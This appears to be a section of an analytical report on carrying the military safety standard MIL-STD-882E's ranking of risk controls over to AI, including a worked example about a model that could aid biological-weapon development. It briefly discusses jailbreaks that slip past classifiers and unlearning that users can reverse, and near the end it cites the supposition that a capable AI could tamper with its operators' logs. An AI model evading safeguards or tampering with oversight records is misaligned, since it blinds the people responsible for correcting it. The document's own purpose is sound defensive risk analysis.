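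*A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT master's thesis that Leveson supervised, proposes a different risk matrix. The method starts with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and work out how those actions could lead to a loss, even if no component fails. Gregorian and Yoo then rate severity as usual, but replace probability with a measure of how effective the mitigation is. They discuss reduction through system design, then detection with a response, then training and procedures, a sequence close to the order of precedence.

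This would help with the hydraulic line, where redesign and training were both rated 1E, because a scale that reflects the kind of measure would distinguish them. It would help even more with new software, because a team knows which safeguards it has chosen long before it has any failure data. However, such a matrix relies on the ranking being right, so a careless design change could score better than a thorough inspection. Officials also could not use it to estimate how often to expect a mishap. Gregorian and Yoo tried their method on a future military helicopter, which is reasonable evidence that engineers can use it, but not that it predicts accidents any better.

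### AI guidance outside the standard

The Department of Defense has put most of its advice on AI in documents other than MIL-STD-882. Its *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) covers unmanned vehicles and includes a section on machine learning. Slides from the NDIA, a defense industry association, describe the unmanned-systems guidance as adding detail to 882's tasks for autonomous and learning systems.

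Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest replacing the analysis that trained models make difficult with questions about where the training data came from, whether it is real or synthetic, whether an outsider will review it, and how the model will handle corrupted inputs. They developed these questions using a fictional pair of robots that deliver hazardous packages, and they counted handing a package to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. The existing method for finding the dangerous functions still worked, because neither severity nor control depends on whether software has learned its behavior, but problems began with the level of rigor.

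*Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) lists fourteen level-of-rigor tasks across five stages of development. Army slides on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also call for adapting the level of rigor to AI. By October 2024, the Pentagon had used an NDIA conference to outline an AI course for safety engineers, with such tasks in the syllabus. These tasks can expose a poor dataset, but they provide weaker evidence than an analysis of ordinary code because two models trained on the same data can respond differently to an image that neither has seen.

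The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development.

Spreading the advice across so many places also causes problems. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary AI program and an imaginary conventional one through the planning stage of the department's main process for buying software. They found weak or missing direction on training data, when to retrain a model, and what to do when its performance drifts. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each program office had to interpret them for itself. The paper covers purchasing rules, not 882E, but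 a safety team needs the same information because each retraining changes the truck's model, and the team has to know which earlier test results are still valid.

### Change 1 and the wait for 882F

Change 1, the September 2023 amendment on civilian harm, did not address AI. Hales lists its changes as a new definition, an added source of requirements that a program must identify, and some updated citations and wording. A speaker at an NDIA conference in October 2023 reported that 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

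The amendment could still affect AI weapons indirectly. The policy behind it called for features such as a planned way to abort an attack after launch. This engineered feature could help if a model selected the wrong target.

A fuller revision, 882F, was still conditional in October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega. The joint working group had to recommend it and the Defense Standardization Council had to approve it. The Air Force would then prepare 882F in increments, with an 882G to follow. The office of the department's chief digital and AI officer takes part in the working group, but DeLuca and Vega did not say how many of the 62 gaps concern AI.

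As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have published 882F. The U.S. Air Force instruction of May 2026 and *Managing Inherent Risk*, an August 2026 paper on risk in defense systems, both cite 882E with Change 1. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, note that a separate department instruction requires a program's lead systems engineer to apply 882E's method. For a trained model, that engineer still has to use the 2012 software tables unless the program gets formal approval to use its own.

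## How AI safety writers use the order of precedence

AI safety writers rarely use the order of precedence. A few cite MIL-STD-882, but mostly for its definitions and risk matrix. Others rank their measures using a similar list from an international guide. The rest borrow system safety as a general way of thinking, often from Leveson, without ranking measures.

### Writers who cite the standard

Heidy Khlaaf is responsible for much of the direct borrowing from MIL-STD-882. She, Mishkin and colleagues rated the hazards of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They adapted 882E's severity categories to include harms such as discrimination and manipulation, and combined them with the usual probability levels. In one example, Codex writes code that assumes gender is binary, and the finished application misgenders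 people. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, which their scheme calls unacceptable, and expected controls to reduce it to 2C, which senior managers may accept or reject.

The controls for that hazard were setting usage policies, blocking some outputs, documenting the model's limitations and curating the training data. Under the order of precedence, curating the data would come near the top and documentation at the bottom. Khlaaf and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend an order of priority, because the best choice depends on each system's costs and capabilities. They pointed to the British ALARP principle, under which the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

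ALARP doesn't replace a ranking, because it covers when to stop reducing risk, which 882E leaves unclear, while the order of precedence covers what to try first. Another Codex example suggests what can go wrong without a ranking. Khlaaf and colleagues rated the risk of someone using Codex to help build a weapons system as 1E, because the model was not yet capable enough. With limits on how much code a user could generate, they changed the rating to 3E, which is a lower severity at the same probability. Both ratings fall in the band "acceptable with management review", so the limits did not change the decision. It is also unclear why a usage limit would make a weapon less deadly rather than harder to build.

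In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) recommended 882E as a foundation for AI risk frameworks, preferring it to hardware methods built around random part failures because 882E covers the whole system. That report also uses the standard's risk index but not its order of precedence.

Other papers make less substantial use of 882E. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) discusses its definitions of risk, safety and acceptable risk. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists it among the standards it draws on, and criticizes people working on AI for often ignoring this literature.

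### The dispute over risk thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite MIL-STD-882 as a standard that calls for eliminating hazards where possible and defines thresholds for acceptable risk. They focus mainly on the thresholds. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without the limits that gave it meaning, which they call "safety revisionism".

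Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show that the system stays within that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to set the limit itself, and that developers promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. A military official who sees the familiar term "safety case" might then approve a system that has never met an established limit.

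Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They write that in many AI safety cases, developers call a model safe because they found nothing wrong in release testing. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests are only part of the argument for its safety. This is close to the reasoning behind the order of precedence.

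*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority will accept without further mitigation. This makes the standard a poor example of a fixed threshold, because it sets no maximum number of deaths. The authority is also a defense official, not an elected body. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set the limits, so in this respect the standard is closer to what they criticize than to what they propose. They also report Starr's own warning that military organizations give too much weight to preserving the regime.

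The developers' best reply is that nobody can yet check a model against a numerical limit. Khlaaf conceded in 2023 that tolerable risk is hard to set for machine learning because engineers can't quantify its failures as they do for older control systems. A capability test at least measures whether a model can do something dangerous. Khlaaf and colleagues tested what Codex could do before they rated its hazards, because its failure modes were poorly understood. Some AI safety writers do address thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) asks developers to set a risk tolerance and keep the risk below it, though it acknowledges that the methods for proving this don't exist yet for the most dangerous capabilities.

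This explains why developers have no numbers, but it doesn't justify letting them decide alone how much risk is acceptable. An AI developer that cannot show it has met any limit could follow 882E's rule for the most critical software, which treats missing evidence as High risk. Someone outside the company would then decide whether to accept that risk.

### Similar rankings from other sources

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) comes closest to applying the order of precedence to AI. It uses the three steps from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The justification for this order is almost the same as for the MIL-STD-882 order.

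Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI measures in order, starting with those that change the training data, then those that change the model and the system around it, and finally those that involve the wider world. They compare filtering the training data to inherently safe design. They say monitoring mainly detects problems and reduces risk only if it triggers a timely response. Feakins and colleagues also draw on Guide 51, and call eliminating hazards the "first line of defence".

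AI safety writers more often borrow from system safety in general than from the order of precedence itself. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons from Leveson's work and argues that technical choices about a model cannot make an AI system safe by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls safety and reliability engineering particularly relevant to general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends layering several imperfect measures and lists examples in alphabetical order. Layering is good advice, but an alphabetical list doesn't show which layer to build first, and a developer could add several weak layers without changing the design.

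### A hazard analysis for a hiking app

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, want developers to analyze hazards in every product that uses machine learning, including apparently harmless ones. The usual obstacle is that the work is slow and requires experts, so they propose that a language model do much of the listing while people make the judgments. Their method modifies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Gregorian and Yoo used for a military helicopter.

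They tried it on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses those groups might suffer and 1,159 hazards that could cause the losses. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising.

For each hazard, Hong and colleagues looked for controls that would prevent it, reduce its likelihood, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the loss. This list resembles the order of precedence, but they used it to generate ideas, not to rank them. They found 10 to 15 possible controls per hazard, some of them impractical.

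A severity rating would have helped Hong and colleagues choose which hazards to work on. One of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions, which could kill someone. The researchers instead designed controls for poor personalization, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. Those were adequate for demonstrating the method, but the trail hazard would be Catastrophic under 882E. The order of precedence would then favor removing closed trails from the data before it reaches the chatbot over adding a weather warning to the chatbot's answers.

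The paper's second look at the dashboard does support the ranking. The researchers realized that nothing in their first design ensured that an operator would check the dashboard, or would keep checking it after too many false alerts. Their remedy was automated alerts, a process for removing false ones and a monthly check-in with the operator, so the control still depended on people. The paper offers one worked example and no comparison with an expert's analysis, so it shows that the method takes few resources but not that it finds the hazards that matter.

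### Biological weapons and the five steps

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model that might help a user make a biological weapon. In 882A's example, the hazard was fuel in the wrong place, not fuel itself. Similarly, the hazard here is a model that gives effective help to someone who wants a weapon, not knowledge of biology. This hazard's severity category is Catastrophic.

The table places five possible measures in 882E's order. Ziosi and colleagues use a different ranking, but their comparisons support where the table places data filtering and monitoring. The other positions are an interpretation of 882E, which predates such models.

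| Step | Measure | What has to go right afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Do not build a model with this capability | Nothing |
| Reduce by design | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | The model must not learn the missing material some other way |
| Engineered feature | Add a classifier, a program that blocks dangerous requests and answers | The classifier must recognize requests that users have disguised |
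| Warning device | Monitor use and alert staff | Staff must act before the user has learned enough |
| Procedures and training | Forbid such use in the terms of service | The user must obey |

Filtering training data is attractive because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is expensive, that filters make mistakes and can degrade the rest of the data, that internet text is in many languages, and that whether a passage is harmful often depends on context. The evidence they cite suggests that filtering may work better for complex scientific knowledge than for simple tendencies such as toxic language. This is encouraging for preventing the development of biological weapons, which requires much specialized knowledge, but they still consider reliable filtering an unsolved problem.

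Feakins and colleagues are more pessimistic. In a short example about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they say developers cannot completely design out the capability because there is so much training data. They then move on to training the model with human feedback and adding further safeguards, which skips a step of the military ranking. Filtering the data might still reduce the hazard even if it can't eliminate it, and under 882E the company would consider that before relying on a classifier. Elsewhere in the paper, they do mention changing how developers train a model to limit such capabilities.

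Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to place in the order of precedence, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar point about "unlearning", which tries to remove a capability after training. It suppresses the capability in most situations, but determined users can often bring it back. Refusal training and current unlearning methods therefore work more like a guard over the hazard than like its removal. A company could call them design alterations because they change the model, but ranking them above classifiers on that basis would overrate them.

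A company might also offer the same model to the public with a classifier and to approved biology laboratories without one. Both versions have the same dangerous capability. The classifier is an engineered feature and the approval process is a procedure, so even if both work well, the company has not eliminated the hazard. The classifier would offer no protection if someone stole the model or gained approval under false pretenses.

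Monitoring is probably weaker here than in an aircraft, where a pilot who sees a warning light may still have time to land. An alert raised after a user has read a dangerous answer comes too late to withhold that answer, but it can still help staff close the account before the next question or notify the authorities. It is therefore most useful when making the weapon would take many conversations.

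### Objections to the transfer

The knowledge that makes a model dangerous may also make it useful. Vaccine researchers and people who want to start an outbreak both need to know how viruses spread. If the harmful uses can't be separated from the beneficial ones, eliminating the hazard means not building the model, and few companies will choose that. 882E's order does not include terminating a project, and a developer can call the first step, eliminating the hazard, "not feasible" as easily as a military program can.

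But a developer can often define the hazard more narrowly, as engineers do with fuel. The company could train a filtered model for the public and a separate, unfiltered one for approved laboratories. Unlike the version with a classifier, the public model would lack most of the dangerous knowledge. This approach would cost more, and the public model would be worse at some legitimate biology. The approach would also fail if the dangerous knowledge were inseparable from ordinary biology. In that case, following the order would at least require the company to acknowledge that it is keeping the hazard and relying on guards.

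A more serious difficulty is that 882E deals with unintentional harm, while someone who makes a weapon intends harm. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and that the two fields differ significantly. Khlaaf answers that analysts can treat a threat as a type of hazard and include it in a wider safety assessment. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) do this in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, a set of slides for the US Department of Defense about language models that look up documents before answering. In the first of their six hazard scenarios, a malicious user generates malicious content.

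Deliberate misuse arguably strengthens the case for the ranking, because removing the capability is the only measure that doesn't depend on outwitting the attacker. Mechanics generally want to follow their training, but an attacker has no reason to obey usage rules, so the lowest step loses most of its value. Engineered features also become less reliable because attackers keep trying. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in a thousand and each attempt is independent, someone who tries a thousand wordings has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Ziosi and colleagues report that a public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

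The probability scale transfers much less well. An attacker, unlike a leaking pipe, looks for the weakest point and may share what works with others, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies Leveson's ideas to AI, points out that a capable AI system could itself become an adversary to the people and institutions overseeing it, for example by tampering with the logs its operators rely on. Monitoring would then be weak for a reason that did not apply when the 1962 list was written.

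A general-purpose model also has no fixed use from which engineers can list its hazards. Khlaaf considers it intractable to assess such a model for every possible use. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea of "general" safety. They compare it to certifying a generic vehicle, whereas aviation authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements.

Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. Each use of a model would get its own assessment. Charnetzki and Pomales similarly tailor their six scenarios to each program. For a fictional intelligence application, they rated the mission impact of malicious use as moderate and of undetected bad answers as high. A public chatbot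 could well need different ratings, and one of their screening questions is whether the public will use the system.

This works best when something enforces the limits. A company can declare that its chatbot is for office work, but a user can still ask it about pathogens. For biological weapons, the company doesn't need a complete list of uses, because it already knows that the capability is dangerous and can test for it. The order of precedence can then rank the safety measures for that hazard. It doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought to list, and Hong and colleagues found more than a thousand candidate hazards for a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.
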